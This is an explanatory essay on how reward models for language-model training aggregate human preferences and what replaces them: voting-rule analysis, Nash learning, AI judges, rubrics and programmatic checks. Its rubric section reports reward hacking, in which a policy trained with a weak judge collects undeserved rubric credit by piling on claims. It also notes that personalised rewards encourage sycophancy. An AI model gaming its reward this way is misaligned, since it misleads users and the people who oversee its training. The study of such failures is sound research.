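A single score can go against a majority even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B and to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

If labellers compare every pair equally often, each answer's share of wins adds up as follows:

- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

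The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first.

| Preference | Actual share of people | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Training stops moving an answer's score when its predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For B, the predictions are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to 1.4. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores must be in the same order as the win totals.

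The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average success against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers this way when people's preferences depend on information the reward model isn't given. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

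B's score is only 0.31 higher than A's, but optimisation can magnify this difference. If the reference model produced A and B equally often, the best policy with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would produce B rather than A about 95% of the time.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the developers want. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one known fault of the Borda count is that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. But in this example, 40% of people put A last, while nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority likes and others strongly dislike. Critics reply that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

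Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice, which can unintentionally change the winner. In the example, every label would then favour A over B and A over C, so A would come first. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win.

The choice of answers to compare also affects the scores. Without C, A would score higher than B. C comes directly after B in both rankings, as a slightly worse version of B might, and its only effect is to give B some easy wins. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies can influence the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a decision about how to measure closeness.

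### What a vote leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion they were told to apply. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but leaves a few without information they badly need.

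Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else. An answer that includes it is worth 1.2 points more per user on average, but loses 80% of comparisons. Each comparison records which answer someone preferred, not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

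An even split between two answers might mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking each person more questions can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough in some simplified models. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

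Labellers who know how their votes will be combined may also have a reason to lie. In the second example, the 60% who want A could pretend to rank the answers A, C, B. B's total would drop from 1.4 to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats such strategic reporting as a central difficulty when groups with conflicting values train one model. It is probably less of a concern with paid contractors than with users or campaigners who care about the result.

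### How often people disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, people preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find their causes, and a single disagreement could have more than one cause.

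| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Headings, lists and other formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Mistakes in the answers account for only a minority of disagreements, though the percentages are rough because the samples were small. Most of the other disagreements concern taste or what the user meant. Conflicts over values, such as whether to answer a question about physically disciplining a pet, are less common in these datasets than conflicts over length.

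Zhang and colleagues found that training a reward model on everyone's labels did not bring the scores of two responses close together when opinions were split, though in principle it should. They tested whether a small gap between the scores predicted disagreement, using a measure on which guessing gets 0.5. Ordinary reward models, including two large public ones and those trained on every individual label, got between 0.40 and 0.49. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

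Disagreement can appear in the data only if developers ask people who disagree, and a better way of combining labels can't make up for leaving those people out. InstructGPT, for instance, had about 40 labellers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that when developers train one reward model on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy optimises an implicit rule for combining those labels, not society's preferences.

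### Comparing answers without scoring them

Instead of scoring each answer separately, a model can be trained to read two answers together and predict how many people would prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it can learn a separate prediction for each pair. Its prediction for A against B also doesn't depend on how often either was compared with C.

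Without scores, "the best answer" needs a new definition. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

P is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from the rival policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, people prefer the equilibrium policy's answers to any rival's at least half the time.

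In the three-way cycle, a policy that always gives answer A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C. The Nash policy, which gives each answer a third of the time, wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. It also changes smoothly as the group sizes change. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, A gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others. A policy trained on those scores without a KL penalty would always choose A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy would still give all three answers, with probabilities of 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C.

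Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities, and it lacks the Borda count's tendency to compromise. Liu and colleagues prove that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In the second example that answer is A, so the 40% of people who put A last would never see B. In practice, a KL penalty would soften this.

The strongest theoretical support for Nash learning comes from a worst-case analysis that Halpern and colleagues describe. In this analysis, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and picks the one they value more from a pair with a reliability set by η. Methods are compared by the ratio of the best possible policy's average value to the trained policy's. For large η and no KL penalty, this ratio can reach at least about η for a policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores. For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and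 no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show which method does better on ordinary prompts.

There is less practical evidence. Munos and colleagues trained several Nash policies to summarise Reddit posts and used a language model to judge the final results. The policies won between 15% and 60% of comparisons with a policy trained by ordinary RLHF, depending mainly on the opponent used in training. Training against a mixture of the current policy and the starting one worked best. The researchers say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either approach is better.

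Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aim to make this kind of training cheaper and more stable. They define an answer's reward as its expected win rate against the policy's own current answers:

r(x, y) = average of P(y beats y′), with y′ drawn from the current policy

For a fixed policy this is a Borda count, but the opponents change as the policy does. In the second example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities gives A a reward of 0.57, B 0.63 and C 0.30, so B becomes more probable at first. As C disappears, B's reward falls because B has fewer easy wins against C. Once only A and B remain, in equal shares, A's reward is 0.55 and B's is 0.45, so the policy shifts to A.

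In practice, Rosset and colleagues work in rounds. They sample several answers from the policy, have GPT-4 judge them alongside answers GPT-4 wrote itself, keep the pairs with a clear winner, and train on those with a loss like DPO's. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The result shows that the method can train a good model, but it is weak evidence of how well the method handles disagreement between people, because GPT-4 supplied all the preferences.

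A pairwise model also needs more computation to rank many answers, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. It can't give a single answer a score to filter by.

### Scores with a spread

Another approach keeps the score but adds a measure of how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for a set of fixed values.

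They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used, so the criterion is hidden context. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. "Helpfulness accuracy" is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons that a reward model predicted correctly.

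| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, ranked by its lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low end of the distribution penalises answers that do very badly on one of the two criteria. This more than halved the preference for harmful answers without reducing helpfulness accuracy, and nobody had to record which criterion each labeller used.

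Distributions also helped Zhang and colleagues detect disagreement, though detection was still far from reliable. Their models scored 0.58 to 0.65 on the measure where ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing, and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as ordinary models did.

Developers also have to decide how to use the spread. A pessimistic rule, which judges a response by its least satisfied users, suits safety. But it would still leave out the information about the Pell Grant, because those users value it at −1 in the invented numbers. The spread shows that people differ, but not who wants what.

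### A reward model for each group or person

Developers can instead train several reward models. They usually sort labellers into groups, by demographics or by their choices, and fit a reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the overall split of opinion, so the groups don't have to be defined first.

With separate models for the 60% and the 40% in the second example, a system could show both A and B, let the user choose, or give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Each option preserves something that a single score loses. But each model would have fewer comparisons to learn from, and people within a group would still disagree.

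Personal reward models take this further by fitting a reward to each user. No single user labels enough pairs to train a whole network, so these methods usually learn a few shared reward components and estimate each user's weights on them from a handful of choices. A user who keeps picking short answers would get a larger weight on brevity. This approach suits the most common disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' data, because one person's preference for short answers needn't affect anyone else.

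Personalisation suits beliefs and values less well. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and a reward model fitted to one user's approval is likely to reward sycophancy. *Position* (2026) accepts the criticism of a single target but argues that a fixed minimum set of non-negotiable objectives should come first, even though this rules out many preferences people hold. Someone still has to choose those objectives, so the problem of combining people's views remains, though it is smaller.

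### Choosing the voting rule openly

If training a reward model is already a kind of vote, developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. At a minimum, an answer that everyone prefers to another should get the higher score. The Borda count guarantees this, but a trained reward model might not, because it uses the same weights to compute every score and so can't always adjust one without changing others.

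Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length by one learned weight. It can rank answers from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but it can't rank a medium-length answer above both a short one and a long one, even if everyone prefers it. Real reward models use thousands of features, but Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that training a linear layer on fixed features, with the Bradley–Terry loss or many similar ones, can still reverse a unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to some more flexible models.

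Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, train a linear reward layer with a separate adjustment to each answer's score. They require the adjusted scores to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Because only the linear part can score new answers, training keeps the adjustments small and penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong without them.

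They tested the method on rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. The ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 17.5% of the majority or unanimous preferences, and the new method's linear part reversed 1.4%. Both figures come from the statements used for fitting, so they don't measure how well either model would judge new ones. Most of the difference came from preferences that were not unanimous, where the Borda count may go against a majority by design. On unanimous preferences, the ordinary model reversed 2.2% and the new method's linear part reversed 0.4%.

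No rule avoids every objection. Liu and colleagues point to Arrow's theorem, which covers rules for combining rankings of three or more options. If such a rule orders A and B based only on how people rank those two, it must either let one person decide or exclude some outcomes in advance. The Borda count doesn't meet this condition, since adding C in the second example reverses the order of A and B. Majority rule avoids that reversal but can produce cycles.

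### The case for one score

A single score takes little compute, works with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and can filter data one answer at a time. On many prompts, it also loses little information about people's preferences. People clearly disagreed on a minority of pairs in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, and Halpern and colleagues note that the standard method has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. The rule for combining votes hardly matters when an answer has an obvious fault, such as a program that crashes or a summary that contains a made-up fact.

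Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by their average value if people's differences behave like the same kind of random noise for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions about the grant are far more lopsided than opinions about most other content.

Some hidden context can also be added to the prompt. If a user asks for two sentences, or a system knows that a student has a low income, the reward model can score answers for that user without a separate model for each group. This depends on how well the reward model uses the information, and in the RMGAP tests the best model picked the answer that suited the prompt only about half the time.

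## What can take the place of a reward model trained on human comparisons?

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a reward model trained on them also learns people's mistakes and disagreements. DPO trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model. Other methods replace the human judges. A language model can pick the better answer in each pair, write an assessment of each answer, or check each answer against a list of criteria. For some tasks, a program can test the answer.

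### Labels from a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the usual pipeline but replaces the human labellers with a language model. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it uses a list of written principles to reduce the need for human labels on harmlessness. In one labelling step, the language model receives a prompt, two answers and an instruction to choose the less harmful one. Its choice becomes training data for the reward model, just as a person's would.

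The judge's confidence can also serve as a score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines this confidence as the log-probability of the token that names the winner. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, the scores are −0.22 and −1.61. In a Bradley–Terry model, the same gap of 1.39 corresponds to an 80% chance that A wins.

Some developers skip the reward model and have the judge score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), this worked at least as well as training a reward model on the judge's labels. But it requires a call to the judge for every new answer, whereas a reward model needs the judge only to label its training pairs.

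AI judges are consistent, but this helps only if their judgments are right. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and of AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. A widely used judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces, tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model may still be influenced by them, and NVIDIA's developers still have their judge read each pair in both orders.

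*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares an AI judge with scalar reward models, which return a single number. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. A judge scored the answers, and the researchers trained the model with DPO on the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences. When the judge was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave each answer an overall score, averaged over 25 attempts, the trained model did worse than before training on all five benchmarks. When the judge was a Skywork reward model, the trained model improved on three of the five.

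The AI judge sometimes missed obvious faults. It gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to one that contained fragments of other languages.

AI feedback is poorly suited to subjects the AI judge doesn't understand and to questions about what a particular group of people wants. Liu and colleagues warn that an overconfident or biased judge can distort the training target, and they describe work that combines many AI labels with a small number of human ones.

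### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which a scalar model can't do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that scalar models instead rely on patterns common across the whole dataset, such as a polite tone, even for prompts where those patterns are irrelevant.

In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge takes a conversation and two answers and writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each answer. It then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The ranking is used to break ties. If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first gains 1.5 points and the second loses 1.5, for final scores of 5.5 and 2.5.

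The developers train this judge with reinforcement learning on data that includes HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, so it still learns from human judgements, although it is a different form of reward model. It loses a point for every point by which its marks or ranking differ from those in the data, and 10 points for breaking the output format. For example, if the data has marks of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that gives marks of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 gets a reward of −2. The formula ignores the written assessment, so a judge whose marks and ranking match the data gets the highest reward even if its reasoning is faulty.

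The evidence is mixed on whether generative reward models are more accurate than scalar ones. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that they can be on public benchmarks. In *Think Twice* (2025), a judge that took a second, targeted look at the answers was more accurate than the best scalar model, which averaged 78.8%. But Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models, and in *Support Vector Rubrics* a Skywork scalar model averaged 90.3 across three benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for an ordinary language model acting as judge. Training may explain part of this disagreement, because that language model had not been trained for the task.

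Generative reward models are slower than scalar ones because they write out their judgements. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a test in which a scalar model took 18.7 seconds to judge 1,000 samples and a generative one took 92.5. In another test, the scalar model produced one token per judgement and the generative model about 900. Generative models are therefore poorly suited to filtering huge datasets or picking the best of many answers. The survey suggests using a scalar model to sort most candidates and saving the generative model for uncertain or important cases. During reinforcement learning, the policy can also write its next batch while the generative model judges the current one, which hides much of the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

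### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their total weight divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

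Here is an invented rubric for a parent whose toddler has swallowed a button battery:

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get emergency help at once | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that the battery can burn the throat | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests bringing the packaging | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids telling the parent to make the child vomit | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
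| **Reward** | | **0.76** | **0.66** |

The second answer leaves out the most urgent advice but scores only 0.10 lower. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that adding up fixed points can also give the same reward to answers that meet quite different criteria. It proposes predicting how hard each criterion is to meet and how well that criterion separates good answers from poor ones. This method raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over standard training. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10.

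The checklist experiment also tested rubrics. The same 72-billion-parameter judge marked each item on a checklist written for the instruction, and a program helped check items such as required keywords. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general assistance.

| Source of the DPO labels | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
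|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| AI judge, overall mark | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| AI judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that didn't lower any of these scores. Their advantage was in following detailed instructions, which is close to what a checklist measures, while Skywork's model did better on general assistance. Checklists were also less accurate on RewardBench's safety pairs, at 71.4% compared with 93.0% for Skywork's model.

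Marking the answers took 92 hours on eight H100 chips, or about 10 chip-seconds per answer, whereas the DPO training took 3 hours. Most of the marking time was spent asking for 25 marks per item. Asking for five instead reduced the marking time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

How well a rubric works depends on its criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared ways of writing them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria. A policy trained on a judge's overall marks scored 23.9%. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 32.0%, or 35.9% when the model writing the rubric was given a reference answer. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. In the main experiments, using one generic rubric for every prompt worked worse than writing a new one for each prompt.

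Human comparisons can also help train a model to write rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to predict the preferred answer in existing pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards a rubric writer when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

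### How cheap can a rubric judge be?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) measured grading costs on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.6, checking one criterion per call, used about 21,000 tokens per answer and cost $133 per 1,000 answers. Gemma 4 26B, an open model checking up to three criteria per call, used 5,500 tokens per answer and cost $0.45 per 1,000. Most of the saving came from the lower price per token. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run at a similar cost, about $12 for 50 steps of 256 answers each.

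Plesner and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with different judges. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored, on average, one point below those trained with the best judge in each test, though the researchers singled out Gemma after seeing the results. A judge's agreement with frontier models only roughly predicted how well it trained a policy. Very weak judges could harm the policy, and training with Qwen3 8B as the judge left the policy below its starting score even though that judge agreed fairly well with frontier models.

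Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how a weak judge can give undeserved credit during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At intervals, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. On medical prompts, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

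Both judges made similar mistakes. In about a third of cases, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. In about a fifth, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point.

A better judge can't correct an omission in the rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred its answers only when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so training encouraged the policy to keep adding claims. Plesner and colleagues also used rubrics for their final scores, so their results can't show whether weaker judges make this problem worse.

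Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without scores from a panel. They prompt the policy to write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely those answers would be without it. This gap should shrink as training succeeds. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But this measure can't detect what the rubric omits either.

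### Programs that check the answer

For mathematics and code, a program can supply the reward. Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to a problem and four end with the known correct answer. Those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the correct solutions more likely, because their reward is 0.75 above average, and the rest less likely. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the average and the problem provides nothing to learn from, so the Nemotron 3 Nano team removed problems that its starting model always solved.

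Checking a final answer takes almost no computation, though running code can take longer. The same team used at most 50 tests per programming problem to save time. For tasks in which the model uses software tools, a program can check whether a database is in the correct state after the model has finished.

A program can check only what someone has formalised. In one set of about 9,000 tasks, Nemotron 3 Nano had to summarise documents in a specified data format. The program rewarded an exact match with the format and did not check the content, so a summary with every fact wrong could have earned the full reward. A program that compares final answers can't check whether the reasoning was sound.

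Programs can also be too strict, for instance by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that using language models to check answers in science and mathematics improved results by an average of 2.0% over a standard mathematics checker.

*BaseReward* (2025) compares a program with a scalar reward model, using questions that have known answers. The best results came from combining them:

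reward = 1 if the answer matches the known one, and σ(reward model's score) if it doesn't

Training on this reward beat training on the program's correctness check alone on every reported test, by 0.6 to 7.6 points. The reward model's score distinguishes between answers that would otherwise all get 0. But it also brings back the reward model's errors, since a wrong answer that the model scores at 3 gets a reward of 0.95, almost as much as a correct one.

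Most requests for advice, conversation or creative writing have no known correct answer that a program could check a response against. A program can check whether a poem has fourteen lines, but not whether people would want to read it.

### The options side by side

The costs below come from different tests and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Signal | Source | Cost per answer | Suitable tasks | Typical failure |
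|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Human comparisons | One pass; 0.015 seconds on two H100s for a 7B model | Chat, style, large-scale filtering | Rewards surface features |
| AI feedback | A language model and written principles | One judge call per training pair, or per answer if used directly | Harmlessness; subjects the judge knows well | Repeats the judge's biases consistently |
| Generative reward model | Usually human comparisons | About five times a scalar model's time, sometimes much more | Answers that need careful comparison | Scores vary; the reasoning may be wrong |
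| Rubric | Criteria from people or a model | $0.00045 to $0.13 on HealthBench | Detailed instructions, medicine, research reports | Omits what its authors didn't think of |
| Program | Known answers, tests or rules | No model call, but tests take time to run | Mathematics, code, data formats, tool use | Ignores whatever it can't check |

### What laboratories use now

Developers who publish their training methods mostly combine these signals and choose between them by task. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that sends each attempt by an AI agent to a program, a rubric judge or both. If the program fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead. Step 3.5 Flash uses programs for logic and code, a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, and a rubric judge for research reports.

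Developers still use reward models trained on human comparisons to judge the general quality of answers. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines one with fixed rules and an AI critic. Its successor, described in *GLM-5* (2026), uses rules, scalar models and generative models together. The developers found that scalar models are efficient and give more consistent signals than generative models, but are easier to exploit. They also added answers written by human experts, because training only on a model's own answers tends to produce wordy, formulaic text.

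Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe still relies on a scalar model, and Chang and colleagues subtract a linear length penalty from its score.

NVIDIA still uses human comparisons, but to train generative judges. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* trains its judge with the HelpSteer3 method, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) released the judge used for its RLHF. During reinforcement learning in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), programs score some answers and a reward model scores others. NVIDIA also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly with RLHF, whose reward is the average of the judge's scores on several rubrics. The final Super model learns from this teacher and from others that specialise in areas such as reasoning and vision. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of that training and 30% in the second, which concentrated on chat and vision.

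DeepSeek has moved furthest from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers stopped using scalar reward models and instead use rules and tests where answers are easy to check and, elsewhere, a generative reward model with rubrics. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judgements along with its answers. The developers report that this needs only a small but varied set of human annotations.
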